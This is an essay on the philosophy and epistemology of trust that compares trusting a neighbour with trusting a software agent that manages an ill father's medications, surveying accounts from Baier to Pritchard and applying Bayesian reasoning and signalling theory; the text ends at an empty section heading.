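# Evidence for trusting humans and evidence for trusting non-humans

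## What is trust, and which beliefs support it?

Trust is an attitude people take toward those they depend on when nothing guarantees the outcome. Patients trust surgeons, and most people trust a stranger who gives them directions. The surgeon may make a mistake and the stranger may lie, so philosophers ask when the risk of trusting is reasonable. Annette Baier complained in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) of a "strange silence" on the topic in the moral philosophy she knew, and her paper started much of the debate that followed. That debate takes trust between two people as its model. People also talk of trusting banks, governments and robots, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust*, most philosophers would accept such talk as coherent only where it shares important features with trust between persons. We therefore need to identify the grounds for trusting a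 person before asking which of them apply to other trustees.

Suppose your father is ill and you have to go abroad for two weeks. He takes several medicines, including a blood thinner whose dose changes with his blood tests, and he can no longer keep track of them himself. You could put a neighbour in charge of the medicines, or a software agent, which is a program that acts on someone's behalf without step-by-step instructions. The agent would read the clinic's messages, unlock the right compartment of a pill dispenser and order refills.

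You are the trustor here, and the neighbour or the agent is the trustee. The usual formula, "A trusts B to do X", adds a third element, which is what you trust the trustee to do. Trust rarely covers everything, so you might trust the neighbour with your father's tablets but not with his bank card. Baier prefers to say that A trusts B with some valued thing C, because this leaves room for discretion. You cannot write down everything that might happen in two weeks. If your father vomits his evening tablet while you are asleep in another time zone, somebody else has to decide whether to give him another, wait, or ring the pharmacist. Discretion has limits, though. Baier remarks that a babysitter who repaints the nursery purple has overstepped, however kind the intention. So has a neighbour who decides that the blood thinner is doing your father no good and stops it.

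All this leaves you, or in this case your father, vulnerable, and you accept that. On Baier's first definition, roughly, you trust someone when you let them have the power to harm you, knowing that they might bear you ill will or not care about you, but not expecting either. You could reduce the vulnerability by putting a camera over the kitchen table and telephoning every night, but past some point, which nobody has specified exactly, more checking means less trust. Some precautions don't seem to reduce trust. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the example of parents who buy extra insurance before they lend their teenager the car, but still trust the teenager.

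### Trust and reliance

To rely on a person or thing is to plan on them doing something. You rely on your alarm clock, the bridge you drive over, and your neighbour. You can rely on them even if you have doubts. Most philosophers hold that trust is reliance plus something else, but they disagree about what else it involves.

Baier's example has become the standard way to show that trust adds something to reliance. Immanuel Kant supposedly took his walks so regularly that his neighbours could set their clocks by him. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. People who trust, by contrast, can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". You will be annoyed if the pill dispenser's battery dies, but if the neighbour goes to the seaside and leaves the tablets in a drawer, you will also have a complaint against her.

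One explanation of the difference is that there are two kinds of expectation, which *An Overview of Trust and Some Key Epistemological Applications* (Dormandy, 2020) distinguishes with an example about washing up. Even when it is your turn to do the dishes, you can expect *that* your partner will do them, because he usually does. When it is his turn, you can expect it *of* him, even while predicting that he will forget. Kant's neighbours had only the first kind of expectation, which is a prediction. Your attitude to the neighbour with the tablets also includes the second kind, which is a demand, and on most philosophical accounts that demand is part of what makes your attitude trust.

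A person can rely on others with high confidence without trusting them. Baier imagines shoppers who have learned that someone poisoned food on the local shelves. They may keep buying there, counting on the new security guards to frighten off the poisoner. They have stopped trusting, even though they may be quite right to feel safe.

Many social scientists don't use the distinction. For the sociologist Diego Gambetta, trusting someone means assigning a high enough probability to their doing what you need. Karen Jones, in *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, objects that a category so broad is useless. It includes people who act from fear, habit, vanity, virtue or love, and we can conclude nothing general about them except that they are likely to do the thing in question. A neighbour who gives your father his tablets because your brother is watching and one who gives them because she cares about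 him may have the same record so far, but you would predict very different behaviour from them in the week your brother goes home. The probability matters, but to estimate it for new circumstances you usually need some idea of why the person acts as they do.

### Competence and motive

Two beliefs make it reasonable to leave the medicines with the neighbour, and together they can be called the trust-supporting belief. You believe that she can do the job, which means reading the labels, following a changed dose, noticing when something is wrong and knowing whom to ring. You also believe that she will actually do it, even on an evening when she is tired and has guests. Besides skill with tablets, competence here may include moral know-how, such as an understanding of what honesty requires. A neighbour who thinks it kind not to mention that your father fell on Tuesday may be fond of him, but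 she lacks the understanding of honesty you were counting on.

You can believe that someone means well without believing that they are competent, and the reverse. In her lectures *Trust* (1991), Baier retells a John Updike story in which a father coaxes his three-year-old son to jump into the deep end of a pool, fails to catch him, and pulls him out choking. The mother slaps her husband. The boy grows up still trusting his father but distrusting his mother, whose anger was dependable. Baier does not find this so strange, because the father was fond of the boy and had misjudged what the two of them could manage, and incompetence is easier to remedy than ill will. Goodwill is less reassuring when someone is giving a blood thinner, because an overdose is just as harmful when it comes from someone who cares. Each belief also needs its own evidence. If the neighbour plays cards with your father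 every Thursday, you can infer that she likes him, but not whether she can read a dosing chart.

Philosophers largely agree that trust requires some belief or optimism about the trusted party's competence. They disagree about what second belief it requires, and four accounts of that belief have shaped the debate.

Russell Hardin's account of trust rests on self-interest. The neighbour values her relationship with you and wants it to continue, perhaps because you feed her cat every August, so she has a reason of her own to take your interests seriously in the matter of the tablets. Hardin says that she "encapsulates" your interests in hers, and that to trust her is to expect that she does. The account suits dealings with people when you know little about them except what is to their advantage. Jones challenges it with a case Hardin himself took from *The Brothers Karamazov*. An army officer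 lends army funds to the merchant Trifonov, who trades with them, and both profit. When the officer's posting ends, Trifonov keeps the money and denies that there was ever an arrangement. Jones concludes that Trifonov had never responded to the officer's dependence on him, and had tracked the officer's expectations only while it was profitable to meet them. Hardin's account correctly predicts when Trifonov will default, but it also implies that he was trustworthy until then, which is harder to accept.

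Baier thinks the missing element is goodwill. You depend on the neighbour caring at least a little about your father or you, not on her fear of you or on habits that have nothing to do with either of you. This explains betrayal well, because the person who betrays you turns out to lack the goodwill you counted on. But goodwill is hard to define. If it means friendly feeling, you cannot trust the district nurse who finds your father insufferable, even if she has never missed a dose. If it also covers her conscientiousness, honesty and integrity, Jones thinks it becomes a "meaningless catch all" for any decent motive, whether or not the motive has anything to do with you. Jones once defended a goodwill account herself, but gave it up for this reason.

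Jones's replacement definition is simpler. B is trustworthy for A in some domain if B is competent in that domain and would treat the fact that A is counting on her as a compelling reason to act. A compelling reason can still be outweighed, as when the neighbour misses a dose because her own child is in hospital. People may respond to being counted on out of friendship, professional conscience or other motives, and Jones does not think one has to choose among them. Fear is different, because a frightened neighbour keeps careful track of what you expect only as a sign of what will bring punishment. If she learns that no punishment is coming this time, your counting on her no longer moves her. A familiar objection is that people often trust others who don't know they are being trusted. Baier mentions passengers who fall asleep on trains, trusting the strangers around them not to take advantage.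 Those strangers can hardly respond to trust they haven't noticed. Jones can answer part of this, since her definition concerns what someone *would* do if counted on, and a stranger may have that disposition without ever using it. The case remains awkward for her if the passengers were safe that night for reasons unrelated to anyone's responding to them.

Katherine Hawley dropped motives from the account. To trust the neighbour to give the tablets is to believe that she has a commitment to do so and to rely on her to meet it, whatever her reasons for meeting it. To distrust her is to believe she has that commitment but not rely on her to meet it. For Hawley, commitments can be explicit or implicit, and can come with a role or a promise. In her example, you always bring too much food to work and a colleague eats what is left. The colleague relies on you but does not trust you. But once the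 two of you are in the habit of planning those lunches together, the colleague may fairly feel betrayed if you bring nothing one day.

This account usefully covers distrust as well as trust, but it faces counterexamples. Tallant (2017), in *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust*, describes a woman who has an offer from one friend to water her plants but accepts another friend's offer instead, because he has been low and the errand will get him out of the house. She knows of the first friend's commitment and doesn't rely on it, but she plainly doesn't distrust that friend. Tallant repairs the definition by adding that distrust requires reservations about whether the person can be relied on. A case from Andrew Kirton, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is harder to accommodate. An enlisted sailor in the water after a shipwreck trusted his navy rescuers to ignore their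 duty to pick up officers first, since the officers were relatively safe in lifeboats. He felt betrayed when the rescuers did their duty. If he really trusted them, he trusted them to break a commitment.

None of the four accounts is generally accepted. If you are on a neighbour's doorstep with a bag of tablets, the disagreement matters because the evidence you should look for depends on which account is right. On Hardin's view, the fact that you feed the cat every August is about the best evidence you have, though it is much weaker if you have just put your house up for sale. On Baier's view, it counts for little, and you would do better to find out how the neighbour treats your father when she has nothing to gain. A habit of keeping strict track of favours might even count against her, since Baier thinks that too much calculation of gains and losses is a reason to stop trusting someone.

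If Jones is right, you want to know what the neighbour did in the past when someone was counting on her and she faced no reward or penalty. You also want to know whether she understood what they were counting on her *for*, because people who misunderstand this either meddle or fail to do what was needed. A promise to look after the tablets would help, mainly by making it clear to both of you that you are counting on her. On Hawley's view, the promise also creates the commitment you are relying on. You then need evidence that she keeps her commitments, including the ones she regrets, but her reasons for keeping them don't matter.

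A long record of being kind and punctual would support all of these beliefs to some degree, which is probably why people seldom worry about the differences between them in ordinary life. The differences become clear when something changes, for example when the neighbour quarrels with your father or learns that you are moving away. They also become clear with the software agent. The company that runs it may want to keep you as a customer and may have made you promises, but whether the agent itself can have an interest, goodwill or a commitment is a separate question.

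### When trust is justified

Suppose the neighbour has excellent references, twenty years of good conduct and a nursing certificate, but has secretly been stealing painkillers from elderly people for most of that time. Your trust in her is justified, because your evidence was good, but it is not well-grounded, because she is not trustworthy. Now suppose you were late for your flight and gave the tablets to the first person you saw, who happened to be a conscientious retired pharmacist. That trust is well-grounded but not justified, because you had no evidence that the person was trustworthy. The philosopher J. Adam Carter, whose view the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, compares trust to a shot in archery, which succeeds or fails depending on whether it hits the target. A shot can also hit by luck, so if you come home to find your father well and the dispenser empty, you have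 learned something about whom to trust next time, but not that you were reasonable the first time.

The phrase "trust-supporting belief" is deliberately cautious, because philosophers dispute whether trust is itself a belief. Hardin held that "I believe you are trustworthy" and "I trust you" mean the same thing. Others point to a shopkeeper who puts a convicted thief on the till without any firm view about whether he will steal, or to a parent who trusts a teenager in the hope of making them more trustworthy, which philosophers call therapeutic trust. Jones's earlier work treated trust as closer to an emotion, a kind of optimism that directs attention toward whatever supports it. Simpson (2023), in *The Value of Trust*, thinks it is a mistake to look for a single attitude of trust, because people apply the word to several different things. This report doesn't need to settle the dispute, because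 even if you can trust the neighbour without believing that she will do what you trust her to do, that belief is normally the reason you would give if your sister asked why you had left your father's medicines with her.

Internalists about justification hold that the reasons that make trust rational must be available to the trustor. Hardin is the clearest case. On his account, you roughly estimate whether someone will be trustworthy and correct the estimate as you learn more. He insists in *The Street-Level Epistemology of Trust* that people have to choose based on what they know, so two people may reasonably differ about the same neighbour. One of them may have had bad experiences early in life, which Hardin allows can leave a person with less capacity for trust later.

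Externalists deny that the trustor needs access to the reasons for their trust. On the most common version, trust is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to judge people correctly. You may not know why you trust the neighbour, though it could be because of her tone of voice or the way she once returned a parcel. Externalists of this kind will still call your trust justified if your sense of people does pick out the honest ones.

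The externalist view has some merit, because people often cannot explain how they know what they know about one another, and they would rarely trust anyone if they first needed a full list of reasons. But what feels like a sense of someone's character can be a reaction to their accent, class or skin colour, and an externalist theory does not require you to check. When a mistake could put your father in hospital, it seems reasonable to ask for grounds that you can state and examine. The externalist test is also demanding, because being a reliable judge of one kind of trustee does not guarantee that you are a reliable judge of another. A feel for character that has served you well with neighbours for thirty years might be useless for judging a program that runs a pill dispenser.

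## Can something that is not human be trustworthy, or only reliable?

Your neighbour is capable of caring about your father, even if she turns out not to. It is less clear that the software agent is. If you know that a thing cannot have goodwill or a conscience, nothing it does can count as evidence that it has them. Thirty years of perfect timekeeping, for example, is no evidence that a clock cares about you. So before comparing the evidence about people with the evidence about machines, we need to know what that evidence is supposed to establish.

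Many philosophers hold that machines can be reliable but never trustworthy. *Trust, trustworthiness and the moral dimension in human-AI interactions narrative* (Donati, 2024) describes this as the prevailing view. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) and *Limits of trust in medical AI* (Hatherley, 2020) set it out in detail.

### The argument that machines are only reliable

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

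1. Trusting someone involves more than relying on them.
2. The extra element is either a belief that they have the right kind of motive, or a demand that they must answer for failing to meet.
3. AI systems have no motives of the right kind.
4. AI systems cannot answer for what they do.
5. So people can rely on AI systems but cannot trust them.

Hatherley supports the familiar distinction between trust and reliance with the example of a burglar who relies on a homeowner to leave her house at nine every Monday but can hardly be said to trust her.

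The claim about motives and answerability comes from accounts of human trust. Ryan sorts these into "rational" accounts, on which trust is a prediction, "affective" accounts, which require goodwill, and "normative" accounts, which require an obligation. He grants that people can have confidence in an AI system, that it can be competent, and that they can be vulnerable to it, which is all a rational account requires. But he thinks a rational account describes only reliance, since on that account women could trust a sexist employer who treats them well only because he fears the law. Even Hardin, whose theory rests on self-interest, said that he would not trust a "fully programmed automaton" that served his interests, though he might rely on it heavily.

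The premise about motives is less secure than it looks because the two papers make different claims. Hatherley writes that AI systems have no motivation. Ryan allows that engineers may program a machine with motivational states, but he denies that it feels satisfaction or suffering, and concludes that nothing matters to it, including your counting on it. Suppose the software agent finds that the usual pharmacy has run out of the blood thinner and tries four others until one has it. It has a goal in some thin sense. If that is enough, a machine that feels nothing might still satisfy Jones's definition, which requires that the trustee would treat your counting on it as a compelling reason to act. If motives have to be felt, calling four pharmacies is very weak evidence of one, since a machine without feelings could do the same. Ryan also limited his argument to narrow AI, systems built for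 specific tasks, because in 2020 he regarded anything more general as speculative. An agent that reads letters, orders drugs and runs a dispenser doesn't fit that description well, so his premise needs new support before anyone applies it to such an agent.

The premise about answerability is stronger. If an AI system misdiagnoses a patient and the patient dies, Hatherley thinks it would be misguided to blame the system. We would hold its designers, the supervising doctor or the hospital responsible. Ryan discusses a story by Herman Tavani about a robot chauffeur that will not run a red light when Tavani's wife urgently needs to get to hospital. Tavani feels let down but admits that it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal, because its programming left it no freedom to do anything else. Ryan also worries that calling a machine trustworthy helps its makers avoid responsibility. Some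 writers argue that nobody can fairly be held responsible for a machine that learns and acts in ways its designers did not foresee. Ryan replies that a carmaker cannot escape responsibility for a crash by saying that the car made its own decision.

That reply is right about who should pay, but it doesn't show that the machine is untrustworthy. A delivery firm pays when its driver hits a parked car, and the driver may still be trustworthy. The support for the conclusion comes from the narrower point that blaming the machine itself would make no sense.

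### Dogs and companies

Ryan classes dogs with lifts and computers, as things we can rely on but not trust. If you leave your dog at home and it tears up the couch, he thinks you can be disappointed but not betrayed. Yet his main reason for excluding AI from affective trust, that it feels nothing, does not apply to dogs, which plausibly feel attachment and act on it. If your father's dog barks until someone comes whenever he falls, you could reasonably explain this by its attachment to him. On Baier's goodwill account, that looks like a modest kind of trustworthiness within a narrow domain. The dog falls short of full trustworthiness only because it cannot be held responsible for what it does.

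By contrast, a company such as eBay has no feelings, but it makes promises, and people can sue it. Ryan accepts that you can trust eBay to deal with fraud while merely relying on its website and algorithms. He also discusses an airline passenger who resents the airline for bad service without resenting any particular employee, which suggests that people do make demands of organisations. Some philosophers think the organisation itself has commitments, and others think that trust in an organisation is trust in the people who work there. Hawley, whose commitment account seems well suited to companies, was inclined to treat an institution's trustworthiness and its reliability as the same thing. Miranda Fricker has objected that the two should be kept distinct, because institutions can take on commitments and obligations. Fricker's view seems closer to how you would react if the company that runs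 the software agent broke a term of its contract with you.

Ryan and Hatherley claim that AI systems have no suitable motive and are not answerable. A dog may have a suitable motive and a company can be answerable, so the line they draw is not really between humans and everything else.

### Trustworthiness from functions

Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, think instead that if the standard accounts imply that no machine can be trustworthy, those accounts are too closely modelled on human psychology. They quote Simon Blackburn's remark that we are often content to trust without knowing much about the trustee's psychology. Governments and companies also publish lists of properties that trustworthy AI should have, such as safety, fairness, transparency and explainability. Simion and Kelp find these lists unsatisfactory because they don't explain why each property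 is included.

They propose that to be trustworthy is to be disposed to meet one's obligations. A trustee is maximally trustworthy at a task if its disposition to meet its obligations to do that task is as strong as possible, and the closer it comes to this, the more trustworthy it is. When people call someone trustworthy without naming a task, which tasks matter and how strong the disposition must be depend on the conversation. You and the pharmacist could therefore apply different standards to the same agent.

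Machines get their obligations from their functions, and Simion and Kelp distinguish two kinds of function. A *design function* comes from the designer's intentions. An *etiological function* comes from a history of success. Hearts, for example, have the function of pumping blood because past hearts did so, which benefited their owners and helps explain why hearts still exist. A knife usually has both kinds, since its maker meant it to cut and knives still exist because they cut. Where the two conflict, the etiological function takes priority. Suppose a designer builds a cancer-detection system to crash whenever it encounters an ordinary tumour. The system works as designed, but people keep using cancer-detection systems because they find tumours, so this one fails to do what it ought to and is less trustworthy than a normal one.

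Simion and Kelp use the same case against extending Hawley's account to machines. If a machine's commitments came from its design, the crashing system would keep all its commitments. Hawley also allowed that one can be trustworthy by taking on few commitments. Simion and Kelp point out that a self-driving car that accepted no destination would then have a perfect record. Their account also fits the published lists better. A credit-scoring system ought to be explainable because rejected applicants need to know how to improve their scores, but a tumour detector may not need to be explainable to patients, since few of them could follow the explanation.

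Dong-yong Choi questioned whether a machine can have obligations, objecting that nothing is obliged to do something merely because that is its function. Kelp and Simion (2024) reply in *Trustworthy AI* that the claim is conditional. A satnav ought to guide drivers only when it is working normally in normal conditions, so one that nobody ever installs violates nothing. This answers the case of the uninstalled satnav, but a deeper worry remains. "A heart ought to pump blood" tells us what a good heart does, and it doesn't follow that the heart owes this to anyone. Kelp and Simion believe that the norms governing a machine do entitle you to expect things *of* it, as you expect your partner to do the dishes, so they are not troubled by the idea that an AI system could betray you. They also appeal to ordinary speech. People say they trust their new car and distrust the neighbour's old wreck, and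 anyone who restricts trust to agents has to explain this talk as a mistake. That is a fair point about how people use the words, but when a new car breaks down, most people ring the dealer, which suggests that their demand was on the dealer rather than the car.

J. Adam Carter raised another objection to the account by asking which functions count. If only functions of representing the world accurately count, the account suits tumour detectors but wrongly implies that most other AI is untrustworthy, including systems such as AlphaCode, whose makers optimised it to write useful programs. If every function counts, YouTube's recommender system could be maximally trustworthy while spreading conspiracy theories, because its function is to keep people watching.

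Kelp and Simion choose the second option and accept that the recommender may be trustworthy at keeping people watching. They say it is not trustworthy at preventing conspiracy theories, because that was never its function. Likewise, someone can be a trustworthy gang member by promptly carrying out the murders the boss orders. Rune Nyrup had suggested basing a machine's obligations on the norms that should govern the social practice it takes part in. Kelp and Simion reject this because machines that have replaced factory workers also play human-like roles, and it seems implausible that moral norms apply to a welding robot. In their view, morality governs how people use the recommender but doesn't affect how trustworthy it is.

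The reply is consistent, but it makes the word "trustworthy" much less useful to the person doing the trusting. The gang member is trustworthy to his boss, but you may be his victim. If your father's software agent has survived in the market because it sells a lot of refills, it could meet its functional obligations perfectly while filling his cupboard with tablets he doesn't need. On this account, you have to ask what the agent is trustworthy at, and then whether that is what you need.

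Kelp and Simion also argue that we want an account on which AI systems can be trustworthy, because some already diagnose certain cancers better than doctors, and people who don't trust them may refuse to rely on them and come to harm. But the benefits of trusting something are not evidence that it deserves trust, and a patient who hears that a scanner misses fewer tumours than the radiologist already has a good reason to use it, whether or not her attitude counts as trust. Song (2023), in *Network of AI and trustworthy*, tries to keep the benefits without attributing anything beyond reliability to the machines. On her view, we can trust the whole network of machines and people if the machines are reliable and the people are trustworthy. Kelp and Simion answer that a network can treat a group unjustly even when every person in it means well and every machine works. This is a good objection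 to inferring the quality of a system from the quality of its parts, and it also applies to hospitals without AI.

### Trust as an unquestioning attitude

In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen thinks people are right to say that they trust objects, but for a reason unrelated to obligations. You trust something, in his sense, when you rely on it without questioning whether it is reliable. You trust the ground when you walk across it thinking about lunch. In a muddy field full of gopher holes, you test each step, so you rely on the ground when you put your weight down, but you don't trust it. You can still question something occasionally and trust it, as long as you are generally disposed not to question it.

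Nguyen also has an explanation for why people say that objects betray them. When you stop questioning something, you make it part of your own thinking and acting, so its failure resembles a failure of your memory or your hands. Climbers feel something stronger than disappointment about a bad rope, though he doesn't claim that the rope deserves moral criticism. He thinks this kind of trust exists alongside trust in agents, and the two can combine, as when you stop checking on the neighbour because you believe she cares.

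The unquestioning attitude is real, and anyone who follows a phone's directions has it. But Nguyen's definition describes what trusting is like and doesn't establish when trusting is wise, since you can take an unquestioning attitude toward a rotten ladder. In one respect the attitude makes evidence more urgent, because a person who has stopped asking whether the dispenser works will be slow to notice that it doesn't. The definition also separates trust in an object from trust in its maker. A climber deciding whether to trust an old rope learns little from the manufacturer's good intentions, because what matters is what has happened to that rope.

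There is a practical reason to speak of trusting and distrusting machines. If you can trust only agents, then you can distrust only agents, and the most you can do about a suspect machine is not rely on it. Sometimes that isn't an option, for instance when your father's clinic takes appointments only through an automated system that has already lost two of them. Distrust is more than not relying on something. It involves watching the machine closely, being angry when it fails, and saying so in public, which may push its makers to improve it. Ryan, on the other hand, worries that if people say they trust machines, they may credit the machines with qualities they lack and stop holding the companies responsible. Which danger is greater depends on how people use the words. Someone who refuses to speak of distrusting the machine can still distrust the clinic, which makes up for much of the loss,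 but not if they think well of the clinic and badly of this one system.

Donati argues that those who reject trust in AI and those who adapt existing theories of trust to cover it both leave out the moral side of dealing with machines that make decisions. A faulty self-driving car can do far more harm than a faulty thermostat, since it may kill the children it is taking to school. But high stakes can't fully explain the moral side, because a bridge can kill you too and nobody thinks crossing one is a moral relationship, and Donati doesn't develop a full theory. Her distinction between trusting a system's results and trusting the processes behind them seems more useful. A program that sorts patients' messages by urgency might get most of them right and still regularly put people with poor English at the bottom. A patient could object to that even if her own message went to the top.

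### Reliable but unsafe

All of this assumes that AI is at least fit to rely on. In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, Pritchard (2026) argues that generative AI, which produces text and images, is not fit to rely on as a source of information. He also thinks it is unsuited to the kind of trust we place in people, because it doesn't believe what it tells us, but his argument about reliance doesn't depend on that claim.

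Pritchard accepts that generative AI is reliable in the sense that its answers are very probably accurate. He thinks appropriate reliance also requires *safety*, which means that the outcome could not easily have failed to happen. You would not want to jump with a parachute that opens 99 times out of 100 but has a design flaw that makes it nearly fail every time. He suggests that skydivers carry a reserve because two parachutes could not easily both fail. Knowledge requires safety too. If you believe, based on the long odds, that your lottery ticket has lost, you are almost certainly right. But you don't know it, because you would have been wrong if a few balls had fallen differently. You can know it by reading the result in a respected newspaper.

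Pritchard's evidence that generative AI is unsafe consists mostly of its errors. Systems make up facts and cite sources that don't exist, and when a user objects they usually withdraw the claim at once. Some describe one image correctly but fail on another that people can't tell apart from it. He describes this with Johan Fredrikzon's phrase "epistemic indifference", meaning that the system tends to give true answers because of its training, but has no concern for truth and so can easily give false ones.

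The last step does not follow, because a thermometer is completely indifferent to truth and a good one is still safe. Safety depends on how easily errors happen, which varies with the question and with the equipment around the model. The image finding he cites dates from 2019, so it is weak evidence about the systems people use now.

A lower error rate alone doesn't refute Pritchard, because on his view a one-in-a-million error can still be one that could easily happen, as with the lottery. But a newer system may differ in more than its error rate. Suppose the software agent looks up each dose in the clinic's current instructions, and a separate program blocks the dispenser if the two don't match. A wrong dose would then require two failures at once, as with the reserve parachute. Pritchard allows that developers might make AI safe in this way, and that it would then deserve the kind of trust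 we give to objects. He doubts that AI agents will escape the problem, since people usually describe them as an extension of generative AI. Whether they do depends on what the extension adds, which can include independent checking. His argument gives a good reason not to accept an unchecked answer about a blood thinner, but it doesn't establish that every system built on generative AI is unsafe for every task.

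Near misses matter even if the success rate is 99 per cent, partly because you seldom know the rate for the conditions you are about to face. A parachute that nearly fails in calm air may well fail in wind.

### What to look for

The table runs four trustees through these accounts. The last column asks only whether the attitude is possible, and it always is.

| Trustee | Suitable motive? | Answerable for failure? | Functions it ought to fulfil? | Can you rely on it unquestioningly? |
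|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm clock | No | No | Yes: ringing on time | Yes |
| Dog | Plausibly, from attachment | No | Perhaps, if people bred or trained it for a task | Yes |
| Company | Disputed; perhaps only its staff have motives | Yes | Yes, but these may include making money from you | Yes |
| AI agent | No, if motives must be felt; otherwise open | No; its makers and operators are | Yes, from its design and from what keeps it in use | Yes |

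If Ryan and Hatherley are right, there is no point in looking for signs of the software agent's character, and a kind tone in its messages is no evidence of kindness. You need evidence that the agent works and separate evidence about the company: what it has promised, how it treated customers when something went wrong, and whether anyone answers the phone at night. Philosophers disagree about whether a good record is enough when nobody can explain how a system reaches its results. Sam Baron holds that a sound inductive basis can be enough, while Fan thinks the opacity itself rules out trust. *AI, Trust and Reliability* (Robertson, 2025) defends Baron's view against Fan's objection.

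On Simion and Kelp's account, you should also find out why the agent exists in its present form. Its designers' stated purpose is some evidence, but the reason people keep buying and running it is better evidence, because that reason determines its overriding function. You should know whether the company earns a commission on every refill before you let the agent place orders.

Nguyen's account implies that you need evidence before you stop asking questions, and that you need to know what should make you start again. A software update is an obvious reason to start again, just as a bad fall is a reason to recheck a climbing rope. Donati's distinction gives you a reason to examine how the agent reaches its decisions, even while the results are good.

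To apply Pritchard's test, you would look for near misses as well as mistakes. Before you leave, you could reorder the sentences in last month's letter from the clinic, or write the date another way, then give it to the agent and see whether it still arrives at the same dose.

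## Why can the same behaviour be strong evidence about a person and weak evidence about a machine?

Suppose that before you leave, you write to the neighbour and the software agent to ask what each would do if your father vomited his evening tablet. In similar replies, both promise to ring the pharmacist before giving him another, ask whether he usually takes the tablet with food, and say they hope you aren't worrying too much. The neighbour's reply is fairly good evidence that your father will be in safe hands, but the agent's may be almost no evidence of that, even if the agent is excellent.

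The difference comes from the logic of evidence, so it arises whichever account of trustworthiness you accept. It requires only a claim about the trustee that matters to you and might be false, here, for example, that the trustee will give the right doses and tell you promptly if something goes wrong.

### Revising an estimate

Hardin treats trust as an estimate that you correct as you learn more. He thinks close relationships with repeated dealings are only one source of the relevant knowledge, although many writers tie trust to them. A single message from someone you barely know can therefore also change your estimate. You can use Bayes' rule to calculate how large the change should be.

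The rule is simplest when you express probabilities as odds. A probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and a probability of 80% is odds of 4 to 1. Then:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. If the ratio is 1, the evidence gives you no reason to change your confidence in the claim.

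Suppose you have 100 trustworthy neighbours and 100 untrustworthy ones, and that 80 of the trustworthy ones and 20 of the untrustworthy ones would send a warm, fluent and careful reply like the one you got. Of the 100 who would send it, 80 are trustworthy, so the reply should raise your confidence that the sender is trustworthy from 50% to 80%. Now suppose there are 100 trustworthy AI agents and 100 untrustworthy ones, all trained by their developers to reply in this way, and that 95 of the trustworthy ones and 90 of the untrustworthy ones do so. Of the 185 that send the reply, 95 are trustworthy, so your confidence should rise only from 50% to about 51%.

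| | Neighbour | Software agent |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a warm, careful reply if trustworthy | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Probability of the same reply if untrustworthy | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Likelihood ratio | 4 | 1.06 |
| Belief before the reply | 50% | 50% |
| Belief after a warm, careful reply | 80% | 51% |
| Belief after a curt, careless reply | 20% | 33% |

I made these figures up, and the result depends on them. If only half of the untrustworthy agents could write such a reply, your belief would rise to 66%. But the figures illustrate a mistake people make, which is to ask only whether a trustworthy helper would answer this way. The agent does better than the neighbour on that test, because a trustworthy agent is *more* likely than a trustworthy neighbour to write a good reply. The strength of the evidence also depends on how likely an untrustworthy helper is to write one.

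A ratio near 1 doesn't count against the agent. If you had good reasons to be 90% confident in it beforehand, you should still be about 90% confident after reading its polite reply. A curt, careless reply would be more informative, since on these figures it would halve the odds.

Reading more replies helps less than you might hope. Even if each one were independent evidence, you would need about 26 to get from 50% to the 80% you reached with one message from the neighbour. The replies aren't independent, because the same training produced all of them. Once you know that the agent writes kindly about tablets, you can predict that it will write kindly about blood tests.

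The starting probability also matters, though where it should come from is a separate question. Someone whose past has left them only 10% confident in neighbours would rise to 31% after the same message that took you to 80%, even if you both agreed completely about the strength of the evidence. The rule also explains why thirty years of perfect timekeeping can't show that a clock cares about you, because your odds start at zero, and zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. The problem with the agent in the table is different, because it may well be trustworthy in the sense you need, but its reply is poor evidence of that.

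### Signs that the untrustworthy find hard to show

A theory of trust developed by the economist Michael Bacharach and the sociologist Diego Gambetta helps to explain why only 20 of the 100 untrustworthy neighbours would send the reply. You cannot observe honesty or goodwill directly, so you go by signs, such as a steady look, an accent or a remembered birthday. You then have to decide whether to trust the signs, because untrustworthy people can show them too. Bacharach and Gambetta call someone a mimic if they lack a quality and deliberately show a sign of it to seem to have it. Hiding a bad sign, for instance by covering a gang tattoo with a long sleeve, is also mimicry.

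Signalling theory, which comes from the study of rational choice, gives the conditions under which a signal perfectly separates trustworthy people from untrustworthy ones. Trustworthy people must gain more from being believed than they lose by sending the signal, and untrustworthy people must lose more than they gain. The second condition is usually harder to meet. A taxi driver in a city where robbers pose as passengers learns little from a friendly wave, because any robber can wave. A passenger with a leg in plaster is more reassuring, and a face the driver has known for years is more reassuring still.

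Most signals can be faked by some mimics but not others, so they shift the odds without settling the matter. A driver can look for several signs at once, since a robber has to fake them all. The more robbers there are, the stronger the signs must be. Likewise, if you were only 10% confident in the neighbour, you would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 36 to become 80% confident.

Signals stay honest when a cheat would lose more than they gained, even if honest signallers lose nothing overall. The common summary that honest signals are costly is therefore slightly wrong, in a way that matters for machines. *A general signalling theory* (Számadó, Zachar and Penn, 2026) disputes the biological version of that summary. The biologist Amotz Zahavi had proposed that a signal such as the peacock's train is reliable because it is wasteful, and a 1990 model by Alan Grafen seemed to prove him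 right. According to the paper, Grafen misread his own model, in which signals stay honest because a weak male who exaggerated would lose more than he gained.

Their theory concerns evolution, but the point also applies to people. A retired nurse can explain in ten seconds why your father's dose changes with his blood tests, while somebody who knew nothing about it would have to spend an evening reading first. The explanation is good evidence of competence even though it took the nurse almost no effort. Számadó and colleagues add that differences in how much signallers benefit can have the same effect as differences in how much effort the signal takes. A neighbour who expects to live beside you for twenty years gains more from your good opinion than one who moves out next month, so she has more reason to reply carefully.

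The 20 leave out neighbours who are too careless to write back properly, too ignorant to think of the pharmacist, or too indifferent to ask after your father. They are mostly people who know enough, and want your trust badly enough, to pretend to be trustworthy.

### What training does to the signs

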